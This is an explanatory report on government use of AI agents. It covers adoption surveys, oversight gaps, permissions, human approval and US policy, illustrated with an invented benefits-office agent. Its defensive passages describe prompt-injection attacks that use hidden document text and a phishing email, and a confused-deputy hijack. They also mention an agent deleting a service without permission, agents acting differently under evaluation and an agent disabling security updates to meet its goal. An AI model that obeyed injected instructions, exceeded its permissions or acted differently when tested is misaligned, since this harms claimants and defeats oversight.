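# Monitoring and playbooks for government use of AI agents

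## What AI agents do in government and who must be confident in them

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions in other software. Public bodies have started to use agents for office work such as drafting routine reports, reviewing email and searching policy documents, and the same technology could update a tax record or process a benefit claim. Before an agency hands over such work, somebody has to test the agent and decide what it may access or change. Somebody also has to monitor it once it is running and know what to do when it makes a mistake. Officials also need a way to share what they learn, such as a playbook, which is practical written guidance for agencies on how to do a job, usually without the force of law.

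### How an agent works

Most current agents have a large language model at their core, which is software trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. The model alone can only write text. Developers give it instructions (the goal and the rules for reaching it), a memory that carries information from one step to the next, and tools, which are software the model can call on, such as a database search or a function that sends an email. They also set the agent's permissions, which determine what data it may read and what actions it may take.

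In a hypothetical example, a benefits office receives 20,000 change-of-address requests a month. A claimant fills in an online form and attaches a photograph of a tenancy agreement, and submitting the form starts the agent. The model receives its instructions and the form, then writes a line that names a tool, such as a search of claimant records, and the details to search for. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the text the model works from. The model then writes its next request, which may be to read the attachment, compare the names and dates, change the address field or send the claimant a letter. The loop runs until the model's output marks the case as finished or passes it to a caseworker.

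Six cyber-security agencies from five countries describe much the same parts in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They add that some agents can create sub-agents to handle pieces of a task.

A chatbot can explain to a caseworker how to change an address, but the caseworker makes the change and might notice that the explanation is wrong. Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) defines agents as systems that perform tasks "without human intervention at each turn", which means people have fewer chances to catch a mistake.

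Governments have for decades automated paperwork with programs that follow fixed rules. For example, if the postcode on a form matches the postcode on the supporting document, the program updates the record; otherwise, it puts the case in a queue. Staff can read such a rule, and the same input always gives the same result. But fixed rules work poorly for cases their writers didn't foresee, such as a handwritten note from a landlord or a claimant who has just moved into a shelter. An AI agent can often handle these cases, but it may treat two nearly identical requests differently, and nobody can find the reason by inspecting the model.

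Unlike fixed rules, agents can also confuse their instructions with their working material, because a language model takes in both as text. Attackers exploit this by hiding commands in the material, a technique called prompt injection. The six agencies give the example of a phishing email whose text gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. In the benefits office, the equivalent would be a tenancy agreement with small print telling the agent to change the claimant's bank details as well.

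The office may not need an agent. The six agencies advise organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, including getting rid of low-value processes. A better online form with a postcode check might handle most of the 20,000 requests (an invented figure), leaving only the awkward ones for an agent or a person.

### How much governments use agents

The main public record in the United States is the federal use-case inventory, the government's list of the ways its agencies use AI. The latest edition came out on 14 April 2026. *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (Global Government Forum, 2026) reports that it has 3,611 entries, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818, and that the total has grown 105% since 2024. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, puts the growth at 69% because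 it starts from a higher total for 2024. The inventory also includes uses that agencies have only planned, and FedScoop reports that agencies had already retired roughly 9% of the listed uses.

This list does not show how many agents the government uses. Its entries range from predictive models to chatbots, and Brookings found that some offices had listed statistical programming languages as uses of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that runs the inventory, decided in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) that it was impracticable to make agencies report every use of ordinary commercial products individually. An agent bundled with an office software package could therefore lack its own entry. The Department of Defense is also missing because it is exempt from certain public inventory requirements, according to GAO, the audit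 office of Congress.

The inventory does show that AI has reached the kind of work in the invented example. Brookings counts 17 entries from the Social Security Administration for AI that supports service delivery and benefits processing. Across government, agencies classed 445 uses as "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is the principal basis for an outcome. Agencies must describe the safeguards on those uses, but they left out some of the required information for more than 85% of the high-impact systems already in operation.

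The largest reported numbers of agents come from the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War), which the inventory leaves out. Its platform, GenAI.mil, gives staff access to commercial AI models. It started in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and later added two rivals, according to Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. In March 2026 the department added Agent Designer, a Google tool that lets staff build an agent by describing it in plain language. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* says the tool is available to all 3 million personnel, "with absolutely no coding experience needed".

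Staff then built more than 40,000 agents in the first week and have deployed over half a million since, according to Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*. Google, which makes the tool, sponsors that page. The department's own figures support the second number better than the first. GovCon Wire's *War Dept Shifting From AI Strategic Enablement to Delivery Focus, Says CDAO* (2026) reports that on 18 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, spoke of about 8,000 agents within 48 hours and 20,000 after two weeks. If the launch was on 10 March, as DefenseScoop (2026) reports, Stanley was speaking on the eighth day, and his count was half the sponsor's. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks* (2026) reports that an unnamed official put the total at 103,000 by mid-April.

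A month later, Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, gave a House subcommittee a smaller official number of over 60,000 deployed agents. He may have counted only agents in use, whereas the April figure covered every agent that anyone had built. On 26 June his office, CDAO (2026), announced "hundreds of thousands" of agents. Half a million by the autumn is believable on that trend, though it remains a vendor's figure. It is also easy to confuse with a count of the platform's users. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, reports that about 500,000 of its 1.7 million users were on it nearly every day.

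Most of these agents are probably very simple. The 103,000 that existed in mid-April had run about 1.1 million sessions, or fewer than 11 each, where a session is one person using one agent once. At 180,000 sessions a week, the average agent ran less than twice a week, and since a few popular ones ran thousands of times, many must have gone unused for long periods. Breaking Defense's official said that some of the most popular agents drafted standard staff papers, which a person is supposed to review before submitting. Stanley's examples in March ranged from memo-writing to a dashboard that combined four sources of data. A memo-drafting agent is closer to a chatbot with saved instructions than to a system that changes a claimant's record. But it can still read sensitive unclassified files, and its builder may have moved to another post. These are reasons to keep an agent register, which is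 an organisation's list of its agents with the identity, owner and permissions of each.

### Why the stakes are higher for a public body

Because agents take actions, some of their mistakes are hard to undo. Breaking Defense, citing the *Financial Times*, describes an Amazon agent, Kiro, that was assigned to upgrade a software service. It reportedly deleted the whole service to start afresh, without needing anyone's permission, and the outage lasted 13 hours. The benefits office's agent works on a smaller scale. If it enters a wrong address, correcting the field takes seconds, but a letter full of personal details may already have gone to a stranger, and the claimant may have missed the deadline it announced. If the agent got one request in a hundred wrong (again an invented figure), the errors would affect 200 households a month.

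Those households can't go elsewhere, however badly the benefits office treats them. Customers will leave a bank that loses their post, and its managers will see the effect in the accounts. A benefits office gets no such signal, so it learns of errors only through complaints or by looking for them, and people in the middle of moving house are not well placed to complain.

A public body also needs legal authority for what it does to people, and it often has to give reasons that a claimant can challenge. If an agent gets 99 decisions in 100 right, somebody must still explain the wrong one and perhaps reverse it. According to Brookings, administrators can trace the logic of older software step by step when, for example, a database query gives a strange result, but an AI system's suggestion to deny somebody a benefit may be hard to explain or even reproduce.

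A system with traceable logic can still treat people badly. Brookings points to automation failures in Australia and the Netherlands that caused serious financial and psychological hardship, and the Dutch one helped bring down a government. Robodebt, the best-known Australian case, did not involve an AI agent. It raised debts against benefit recipients by averaging their yearly income across fortnights, a calculation simple enough for a spreadsheet. The damage came from applying it to hundreds of thousands of people, who then had to prove the result wrong.

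Because of the risks they list, the six cyber-security agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Read literally, that advice would rule out the benefits office's agent, since a home address is personal data and a family can lose its payment if the address is wrong. An office that goes ahead anyway needs a good argument that its controls reduce the risk enough.

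### Controls and written rules

Pre-launch testing means trying out an agent before it does real work. The benefits office might run it on last year's requests, where staff already know the right answers. Monitoring means measuring the agent's behaviour and effects after launch. An agency needs both, because real requests come to differ from last year's and suppliers update their models. The six agencies add that agents may behave differently during an evaluation.

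People can oversee an agent in two ways. Under human approval, a person must agree before an agent's action takes effect. For example, a caseworker must accept a change of address before the agent can make it. Under human supervision, a person watches the agent and can intervene, but does not approve each action. Officials sometimes describe both as keeping a human "in the loop", which obscures the fact that a supervisor may discover a wrong letter only after it has been sent. An automated reviewer can help by checking an agent's actions and flagging some for people. This reviewer is software, often another AI model.

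All of these depend on the log, the stored record of an agent's inputs, steps, tool calls, approvals and results. Staff also check the log after an incident, an event in which an agent caused harm, broke a rule or acted outside its permissions, or nearly did. Over months, an office that keeps such evidence builds a track record, documented results of real use, including failures, that others can examine. The office can then practise graduated autonomy, giving an agent more authority in steps, with each step depending on evidence from the one before. For example, an agent might start by proposing address changes and later make the simplest ones itself.

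A playbook can explain how to do all this, but an agency that ignores one has usually broken no rule. A binding policy imposes requirements, such as the US budget office's rule that agencies report on testing and monitoring for their high-impact systems. A technical standard is narrower than a playbook or a policy. It specifies something precisely, such as the format of a log entry, so that anyone can check whether a product meets it. Standards become binding when a law, policy or contract requires them.

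### Who must be confident

At the benefits office, the first person to convince is the programme owner, who runs the address-change service and is accountable for its results. The owner asks whether the agent does the job better than the current arrangement, at an acceptable cost.

The security approver asks what the agent can access and what an attacker could make it do. In the US government, this official approves an agent by issuing an authorization to operate after a security assessment. The Pentagon's agents have one for unclassified work, and the official who spoke to Breaking Defense cited it as proof of rigorous controls. The authorization is decent evidence about how the platform handles data, but almost none about whether a given agent's reports are correct. Brookings adds that such an assessment captures a single point in time, while AI systems keep changing.

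A chief AI officer oversees AI across a whole agency and asks which rules apply to this agent, and whether there are other agents that nobody has mentioned. The first question can be hard to answer. Brookings found that two branches of the Department of Homeland Security read the high-impact rule differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement marked uses as not high-impact when the output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection kept the label on uses even when the output was not the sole basis for action.

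Auditors, who may review a case a year later, want to know whether the records are good enough to reconstruct what happened to one claimant without relying on the word of the people who built the agent. Front-line staff want to know whether, when an angry claimant calls, they can see what the agent did and put it right.

The claimant asks whether the office has the right address, and who will fix it if not. Agencies have little reason to expect much goodwill. Brookings cites Pew Research Center surveys in which about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing prominence, and only 17% expected it to affect the country positively over the next two decades. It also cites a survey of more than 13,000 airline travellers whose opinion of airport security had improved. Facial recognition had shortened the queues, but the travellers credited the way officers talked to them.

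## What officials say would make them confident

In April 2026 Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that builds technology for the US government, surveyed more than 100 people who work on federal IT and cybersecurity. It ran the survey online with Market Connections, the polling division of the publisher GovExec. Booz Allen asked what "would give you the most confidence to expand AI agent use" in the respondent's organisation, and each person could choose two of five answers (*AI is Now the Central Challenge of Federal Cybersecurity*, 2026). Better tools for monitoring agents came first with 56%, followed by playbooks and best practices for reducing risk (44%), a proven track record in similar government contexts (42%), and clear governance frameworks, meaning an organisation's rules on who may use AI and with whose approval (38%). Security certifications from third parties came last with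 20%.

The order of the three middle answers means very little. The five shares add up to 200%, so nearly everyone must have picked two answers, and random picks would have given each answer about 40%. In a sample this small, chance can easily move a share of that size nine points in either direction. So monitoring is ahead and certification is behind, but these figures don't show whether officials would rather have a playbook or another agency's results.

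The five answers also didn't include human approval, testing before launch or a reliable way to stop an agent. A benefits manager who mainly wanted caseworkers to be able to undo a wrong address change would have had to pick the closest answer.

Booz Allen's July press release, Booz Allen (2026), reports the result imprecisely. It gives the sample as 105 and changes a track record "in similar government contexts" to success in the respondents' own environments. Under the original wording, 42% of respondents might gain confidence from another agency's results, but the new wording covers only results in their own environments. The release also changes "playbooks and best practices" to "proven" frameworks, although nobody asked respondents whether the guidance had to be proven.

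When the same respondents named the two risks they thought most critical, 56% chose protecting sensitive data, 50% chose actions beyond an agent's intended limits and 37% chose resistance to manipulation such as prompt injection. Tight permissions reduce all three risks, but staff need monitoring to find out whether the permissions work, which may be why monitoring topped the other list. Somebody also has to receive the monitoring alerts. When Booz Allen asked who would be accountable if an agent caused a security incident or failure, 26% named the owner of the programme and 22% the IT organisation, while another 22% said it was unclear.

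Other surveys provide less direct evidence on shared guidance. The accounting and consulting firm EY surveyed 131 federal decision-makers in finance, IT and human resources in late 2025. Of these, 31% called the lack of a standardised governance framework a barrier to using AI across their agency. Although 91% said their agencies collaborated with others on modernisation, only 24% listed sharing leading practices with other agencies among their efficiency initiatives for the year. The market research firm IDC surveyed 258 senior public-sector officials in North America and elsewhere for the computer maker Dell. *Governments eye agentic AI as security worries persist* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 44% would speed up their use of AI only with safeguards for security, privacy and control over data firmly in place, though Dell's release also gave the figure as 46%. This result doesn't show whether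 officials wanted help from other governments.

### What agencies want and what they have

Market Connections ran a larger survey in March 2026 for ServiceNow, which sells workflow software and AI agents. GovExec's *Agencies eye agentic AI but readiness questions linger* (2026) reports that the survey covered more than 200 government technology executives. In *From Adoption to Accountability*, GovExec's white paper on the results, 77% of respondents call defined oversight frameworks "essential". But only 30% have a framework for continuous monitoring, the most common type. The share is 20% for policies on pre-launch testing or general use of agents, 8% for incident response and 6% for overseeing suppliers. Only 29% have a documented procedure for shutting an agent down.

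These gaps are less serious than they look, because most of the agencies had no agent in regular use, and an agency still exploring the idea doesn't yet need an incident plan. However, 15% had implemented agents at least partly, nearly twice the share with an incident response framework. So even if every agency with a framework was using agents, almost half of the agencies using agents had no framework.

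Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. Only 8% have a framework for incident response, yet 84% have documented escalation policies and 79% hold structured reviews after incidents. Perhaps respondents had agents in mind for the first question and ordinary IT failures for the other two, but the white paper doesn't print its questions, so readers can't check. It also says that 79% "mandate" human involvement for critical work such as emergency response, and later that 79% "want" it. ServiceNow's head of US public sector also used "want" (Hurt (2026), in *AI in government*). The difference matters because an auditor can look up a mandate, but an agency may not have acted on what its officials want.

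The executives did distinguish between kinds of work. 78% said their agencies required human approval before high-risk actions, but not before every action, while more than 90% preferred periodic checks for low and moderate risks. GovExec's article puts benefits claims in the high-risk group, but the benefits office would have to decide where an address change belongs. The white paper's definition of high risk includes actions that affect citizens, which would cover all 20,000 requests a month (an invented figure), including corrections to a flat number.

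Officials quoted in the white paper set more modest conditions than the percentages suggest. One wanted enough of a record to trace a wrong decision "without a labor-intensive investigation". Another said the agency's logs weren't foolproof and its AI would still make mistakes, but this was acceptable "as long as it's recoverable" and staff could learn from it. A senior enterprise architect at a civilian agency admitted that "our eyes are bigger than our stomach".

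MeriTalk's *The Agentic Future* is based on a survey of 100 federal IT decision-makers by MeriTalk, a news outlet for government technology, and the consulting firm ICF. Respondents named the controls they would want before letting agents coordinate work across several systems or teams. Identity and access controls specific to agents were wanted by 51%, incident response processes by 42%, and human approval thresholds based on risk, cost or public impact also by 42%. In the benefits office, agent-specific access controls would mean giving the agent its own account, which could change an address but not bank details, so that the log would distinguish its work from a caseworker's. With approval thresholds, the office might let the agent update an address by itself when the claimant is paid by bank transfer, but require a caseworker's approval when the claimant is paid by a cheque sent in the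 post.

Of the same respondents, 94% said their organisations were already prepared on security and oversight, but only 35% had defined rules for human review or escalation. On governance and policy, 92% felt prepared, but only 34% had settled who had the authority to decide and who was accountable. If the percentages cover all 100 respondents, at least 59 felt prepared on security and oversight without having defined rules for review or escalation, and at least 10 came from organisations that used agents in live work without those rules, since 45% reported such use.

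Only 28% of Booz Allen's respondents were very or extremely confident that their agency could deploy agents securely, and half were "moderately" confident. In an August 2025 survey of 200 federal IT decision-makers, also run with Market Connections, 27% were very or extremely confident about managing AI-related cyber risks (EY, 2026). The answer scale probably explains part of the gap between these figures and MeriTalk's 94%. Including the moderately confident raises Booz Allen's figure to 78%, and people who would never call themselves very confident can still say they are "prepared."

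EY's cyber survey is easier to judge than most because EY printed the full questions and every answer, including "unsure". Respondents could describe their controls as partial, and 48% did, while 21% called them comprehensive. If the question had been yes-or-no, that 48% would have had to say either that they had controls or that they didn't. The same problem may also help explain why 85% of respondents in EY's other survey said senior leaders were providing a governance framework for agents, when only 38% of them reported a comprehensive and unified strategy for AI.

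Survey results on human review vary similarly. Workday's *New Research* describes a nine-question poll of 200 federal IT employees that Market Connections ran in June 2026 for Workday, which sells personnel and finance software. Only 32% said their organisations required formal human review of AI outputs before anyone acted on them. In Workday's second account of the poll, three in five respondents said that people reviewed some or most of the agents' workflows and outputs. Both can be true, since staff may review work even when no rule requires it. ServiceNow's 78% doesn't contradict the 32% either, because it concerned only high-risk actions.

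Visibility also appears to be scarce. In GovExec's *From Policy to Practice*, a survey of 275 federal IT and security leaders, 24% had real visibility into what AI systems exchanged with other software through APIs, the connections programs use to communicate. Without that visibility, an agency can't tell whether its agents keep to their permissions. Only 13% enforced security policy consistently across agents, apps, devices and cloud services.

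### Why estimates of adoption range from 7% to 82%

A request for better monitoring carries more weight from somebody who has run an AI agent than from somebody who has only read about them, but the surveys differ widely on how many respondents had one. The highest figure comes from Salesforce's *The Rise of the Agentic Government*, which reports that 82% of government organisations in an IDC survey had "already adopted AI agents".

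| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booz Allen | 105 people in federal IT and cybersecurity | Agents in production | 7% |
| Workday | 200 federal IT employees | Broad use across departments | 13% |
| GovExec, for ServiceNow | More than 200 technology executives | Full or partial implementation | 15% |
| MeriTalk, with ICF | 100 federal IT decision-makers | At least one production or operational workflow | 45% |
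| Salesforce, from IDC | 118 federal, state and local leaders | "Already adopted" | 82% |

Small samples are not the main reason the polls differ. For a random sample, the usual margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share and n the number of people. For MeriTalk, p is 0.45 and n is 100, so the margin is about 10 points and the range is 35% to 55%. The same formula gives 10% to 20% for ServiceNow's survey and 75% to 89% for IDC's, so the three ranges don't overlap. The formula also assumes that everyone in the population was equally likely to be asked and that everyone asked answered. Of these five polls, only Workday's is described as a "random sample", and the formula can't correct for officials who ignore surveys about AI because they aren't interested in it.

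Adoption figures depend heavily on what each survey counts. In Booz Allen's survey, 7% had agents in production and 51% were piloting or testing them, which its press release combined into 58% that had deployed or were piloting agents. In ServiceNow's survey, 8% of agencies had completely integrated agents into their workflows. That figure rises to 15% with partial implementation included and 37% with pilots as well. MeriTalk's 45% includes organisations with agents in only one workflow, and just 10% of its respondents considered agents operationally relevant to their organisations. Hurt says that most deployments still involve a single team and a single use. An agency whose only agent sorts one mailbox would count towards MeriTalk's figure but not Workday's.

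The word "agent" can also mean different things to different respondents. EY showed its respondents a definition of agentic AI as AI that makes decisions and takes actions to complete complex goals with little or no supervision. That helps, but a defence official whose colleagues had built memo-drafting agents on GenAI.mil could still honestly answer either way. IDC's 82% is plausible if its respondents counted pilots and simple assistants, but it would then be a poor measure of how many agencies let software change a claimant's record.

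The figures also differ because the surveys chose different respondents. Among IDC's 118 leaders, 97.5% were key decision-makers or belonged to the team leading AI adoption and investment. They should know what their organisation uses, but an organisation with such a team is also more likely to have adopted AI. Even the two Market Connections surveys, conducted a month apart, produced different figures when pilots are counted, with 37% among the technology executives surveyed for ServiceNow and 58% among the IT and cybersecurity staff surveyed for Booz Allen. This gap is wider than chance would normally produce in samples of this size.

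Several of these reports also present counts of people as counts of agencies. Two hundred executives can't represent 200 departments, and several colleagues may have described the same pilot. Brookings found that federal AI use is concentrated in a handful of large agencies. A sample with many people from those agencies will show high adoption even if most of the government has hardly started using AI.

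All of the sponsors have something to sell. Salesforce sells agents, and its announcement that government leaders think they are ahead of the private sector may make a hesitant agency feel behind. Nearly 40% of IDC's respondents called trusted partners their most critical success factor, which a Salesforce executive took as a reason to choose vendors with a proven track record. But ServiceNow also sells agents, and its figure is one of the lowest. Companies that sell oversight tools also benefit when agencies lack oversight. The white paper recommends an AI "control tower", and so does ServiceNow's federal technology chief. Workday presents its own product as the answer to each of five problems from its poll.

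Some of the surveys are also used to find customers. GovExec's *The State of Agentic AI* presents a February 2026 survey of 100 civilian decision-makers, conducted for ICF, which covered the control mechanisms they consider most important. Nextgov/FCW's *Navigating agentic AI security challenges in the federal boundary* presents responses from 150 senior federal and defence leaders. Its sponsor, Okta, sells identity and access management software, and the report's public summary says the responses "indicate a need for security and governance". Readers must register to get either report, and the publisher says it may share their details with the sponsors.

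A sponsor's influence is more likely to show in which questions it pays for and which answers reach the headline than in false numbers, and none of this means that the pollsters made any up.

The commercial purpose also affects who gets asked. For EY's cyber survey, Market Connections screened respondents for a role in managing AI or making decisions about it, and asked how they helped choose technology suppliers. Only 15% had final approval over that choice. IT and security staff make up most of the other samples. Their views are useful on permissions and monitoring, but caseworkers, auditors and claimants need different things from an agent, and none of these surveys was designed to include them.

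### What six German officials described

Interviews can help explain why officials ask for monitoring when most of them already have approval procedures. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) reviews the research on governing agents and draws on interviews with six German officials from different agencies, three federal, two state and one municipal. Schmitz conducted all the interviews, which were planned to last about half an hour each. He recruited the officials from a course he coordinated on AI in the public sector. Most people on the course didn't volunteer, often because of concerns about information security and privacy.

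Schmitz asked how each agency approved new digital systems, tested AI before use and monitored it afterwards, and then asked what would have to change for agents. Much of the evidence is therefore about older systems, and the officials were partly predicting when they talked about agents.

Officials described oversight as a series of approvals. Separate units handle data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and some can veto a project. Project teams seek approval at specific points, such as when they add a feature or use a new kind of data, and oversight mostly stops once they have it. Only one official knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority specifically over AI. Some officials admitted to "self-censorship", scaling back a project before the compliance units saw it.

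This arrangement suits an ordinary database better than an agent. Suppose the benefits office's data protection officer approves the address agent in January. If the team adds a letter-sending tool in March, that counts as a new feature and should prompt another review. But if the agent slowly gets worse at reading photographed tenancy agreements, nothing prompts a review, and the officer may not find out until claimants complain. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that agencies need continuous oversight, and that the departments using an agent must do part of it because specialist units can't keep up with every action.

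This may not be easy, because officials said staff outside the digital units often had few digital skills and heavy workloads, and saw checking imperfect tools as one more burden. In MeriTalk's US sample, 59% think employees will spend more time validating AI outputs, while 33% have trained staff on agents. If the benefits office simply adds monitoring to a caseworker's existing targets, the caseworker will probably just glance at a dashboard.

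Schmitz and colleagues give a believable account of how an agency can have many approvals and little idea of what its systems are doing. They say they found "strong evidence" that current structures will struggle with agents, but six volunteers from one course can't establish that for the public sector, or even for Germany, and the researchers acknowledge that their results don't transfer directly to other administrations. Officials who had worked in mixed teams, with compliance staff involved in running the project, reported better results. In MeriTalk's survey, 52% of respondents said that agencies needed better coordination between IT, legal, data and other teams, so the problem isn't limited to Germany.

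### Stated and warranted confidence

Officials' stated confidence, which is what they tell pollsters, can differ greatly from warranted confidence, which is what the evidence about a particular agent supports. In EY's survey of late 2025, 81% of decision-makers gave their agencies an A or B for updating old IT systems, but only 22% said that most of those systems had completed the process. An agency can deserve a good grade for unfinished work, but results like these make self-assessment a poor substitute for examining the systems.

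Officials mostly ask for controls: separate accounts for agents, approval thresholds, logs and a way to stop an agent. Having these on paper may be enough to change officials' survey answers, but a control deserves confidence only if it works when somebody tries it. The benefits office could use the agent's account to attempt a change of bank details and see whether the system refuses, or shut the agent down on a busy morning and time how long it takes. Even perfect controls of this kind would be little evidence of accuracy, because an agent can stay within its permissions and still type the wrong house number.

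For accuracy, the office needs proof of performance, such as test results, measurements from live work or another agency's track record. Monitoring tools can help the office get this proof, but buying one doesn't show that the agent is accurate. Suppose staff check a random sample of 500 completed address changes and find five wrong (all figures here are invented). That suggests an error rate of 1%, or 200 households a month, though with a sample this small the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 465. The manager can then compare that range with the caseworkers' own error rate. Another agency's results would help to the extent that its forms, claimants and agent are similar. A security certificate, like the Pentagon's authorization to operate, is little help in judging accuracy.

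Guidance such as playbooks, best practices and governance frameworks can save an agency from working out every test and procedure alone, and an official may reasonably feel more confident having it. In Booz Allen's survey, 44% of respondents said playbooks would make them more confident, but that doesn't show that playbooks prevent mistakes. Showing that would require comparing errors and incidents before and after agencies adopted the guidance, or between agencies that followed it and similar ones that didn't.

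Good evidence can also make officials less confident. The benefits manager might have told a pollster that she was "very confident" in the agent before checking the 500 cases, and only "moderately confident" afterwards. The office would look worse in a survey like Booz Allen's, even though it had learned which addresses to correct.

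## Setting limits and testing an agent before launch

A benefits office that wants an agent for address changes has six questions to settle before launch: whether it needs an agent at all, which tasks the agent may do, what permissions those tasks require, which actions a person must approve, who is responsible for the outcome, and what test result would stop the launch. Taking them in that order helps because an early answer can make a later question unnecessary. For example, if the office decides that the agent won't send letters, the agent doesn't need permission to send them and no caseworker has to approve them.

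### Whether to use an agent, and for which tasks

If a better online form with a postcode check would deal with most of the requests, the office should build the form first and see which requests remain. For a US federal agency, the choice also has legal consequences. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), the White House memo usually called M-25-21, governs how federal agencies use AI. Its definition of AI excludes software that only follows human-written rules, so its requirements would apply to the agent but not to the postcode check. This exclusion doesn't mean fixed rules are safe, since it would also have covered Robodebt's averaging formula.

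From the requests that remain, the office has to choose tasks for an agent, and the six cyber-security agencies are cautious about which ones are suitable. Two are American (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency), and the others are from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026, according to *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown. The guidance contains more than 100 recommendations, none of them legally binding.

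The six agencies sort the risks into five classes. Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its task needs. Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets up the agent, for example if the software checks permission only at start-up. Behaviour risks include an agent reaching its goal in a way nobody wanted. For example, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might turn off security updates because they cause restarts. Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools, as when one agent makes up an answer and the next accepts it as fact. Accountability risks appear afterwards, when nobody can tell which step caused a wrong payment because the work passed through a chain of agents and the logs are scattered. One failure can easily involve several of these classes, so they are more useful as a checklist than as a way to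 sort failures.

Agents are already used for more than the low-risk, non-sensitive tasks that the agencies recommend. The agencies write in their first sentence that agents "support mission-critical capabilities" in critical infrastructure and defence. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 urging those agencies to speed up their work on AI. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees that memorandum and an executive order from the same week as a turn towards caution, but notes that faster adoption is also a stated aim of both. The memorandum presumably applies to the National Security Agency, which helped write the advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks.

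Civilian departments want agents as well. *New TMF investments* (Will, 2026) reports $83 million of federal technology funding for agentic AI and other projects at the departments of State, Agriculture and Transportation. M-25-21 also has special rules for AI in benefits, which implies that agencies are expected to use it there.

The six agencies may not mean their advice to be taken strictly. They recommend human approval for "high stakes actions", which an agent confined to low-risk tasks would never take, and their conclusion tells organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, which suggests that others might follow. On this reading, the advice is a starting point, and an organisation needs evidence to go further. But the benefits office still can't cite the guidance in support of its plan. It could lower the risk a good deal by splitting the job, so that the agent only sorts complete requests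 from incomplete ones, or only drafts a change for a caseworker to enter. The task would still be sensitive, because even the sorting agent would read home addresses.

### Permissions

The six agencies illustrate privilege risks with an invented procurement agent. An organisation lets the agent handle purchase approvals and messages to suppliers, and gives it broad access to the financial systems, email and contract files to avoid friction. Nobody reviews that access after launch. Other agents come to rely on its output without checking it. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool the agent uses and gains all of the agent's access through it. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because every action came from a trusted account.

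Security specialists call this pattern a "confused deputy": someone without authority gets a trusted agent to use its authority for them. A more capable model would not have helped much, since the attacker needed only the access that the organisation had granted. *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025) describes a more modest use in the same line of work at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government. GSA's agents compile regulations, check inputs and generate recommendations for contracting officers. If such an agent can only recommend, an attacker who hijacked it could mislead an official but couldn't make payments.

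The benefits office's agent needs to read only the record of the claimant the form concerns, and to write to one field in it. To limit its access to this, the six agencies recommend checking permission at every request, giving each agent its own identity in a register, and issuing credentials that expire when the job is complete. They also recommend preventing agents from editing logs or extending their own privileges.

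They also recommend separating roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". In the benefits office, an agent could read the tenancy agreement and pass on a name, an address and a date. Ordinary software with no language model would then update the address without seeing the document. An instruction in the small print to change the claimant's bank details would fail, because neither the agent nor the software has a tool for that. But an instruction could still cause the agent to pass on a false address, which is enough for a fraudster who wants somebody else's cheque. The office therefore also has to decide which address changes a caseworker must approve.

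### Human approval and ownership

People who design or run the system should decide when human approval is necessary, according to the six agencies, and should never leave that decision to the agent. They suggest classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. For the address agent, the result might look like this:

| Action | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the form, the attachment and that claimant's record | Agent acts alone | It changes nothing, though it exposes personal data |
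| Update the address of a claimant who gets bank transfers | Agent acts alone if the documents match | Staff can correct the field in seconds |
| Update the address of a claimant who gets cheques | Caseworker approves | The office may never recover a stolen cheque |
| Send a letter with personal details | Caseworker approves | Nobody can unsend it |
| Change bank details or delete a record | Agent has no permission | The task doesn't require it |

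The office should protect bank details by denying the agent the relevant permission, not by requiring a caseworker's approval, because approval works only if the caseworker is paying attention. It also needs a default for cases that fit no row. The agencies suggest that the agent stop and pass anything uncertain to a person.

Someone must then be accountable for the outcome, and the divided answers in Booz Allen's survey suggest that many agencies haven't settled who. For the riskier uses of AI, M-25-21 requires a written impact assessment, signed by the person who accepts the risk. Before that person signs, a reviewer from the same agency who had no part in developing the system comments on the assessment. The memo encourages agencies to choose a signer who is accountable for the programme's results, and it keeps the decision to accept the risk separate from the security approver's authorization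 to operate. In the benefits office, the programme owner should therefore sign, not the IT department or the supplier.

### What M-25-21 requires

The signature is one of several duties that M-25-21 attaches to "high-impact" AI. As in the inventory, the test is whether an agency relies on the output as "a principal basis" for a decision or action. The effect must also be legal or otherwise significant, for example on people's rights, safety or access to government services. Vought lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume are high-impact unless an official explains in writing why a particular use isn't. The benefits category includes applications, continued eligibility and fraud detection.

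An agent that handles address changes can fit these categories, though not obviously. It is detecting fraud when it judges whether a tenancy agreement is genuine, and a claimant who never receives a review letter may lose the benefit. The office would be wise to treat its agent as high-impact. If the office is a US federal agency, it must then list the agent separately in its use-case inventory, even if the agent came bundled with commercial software, because OMB requires agencies to report every high-impact use individually.

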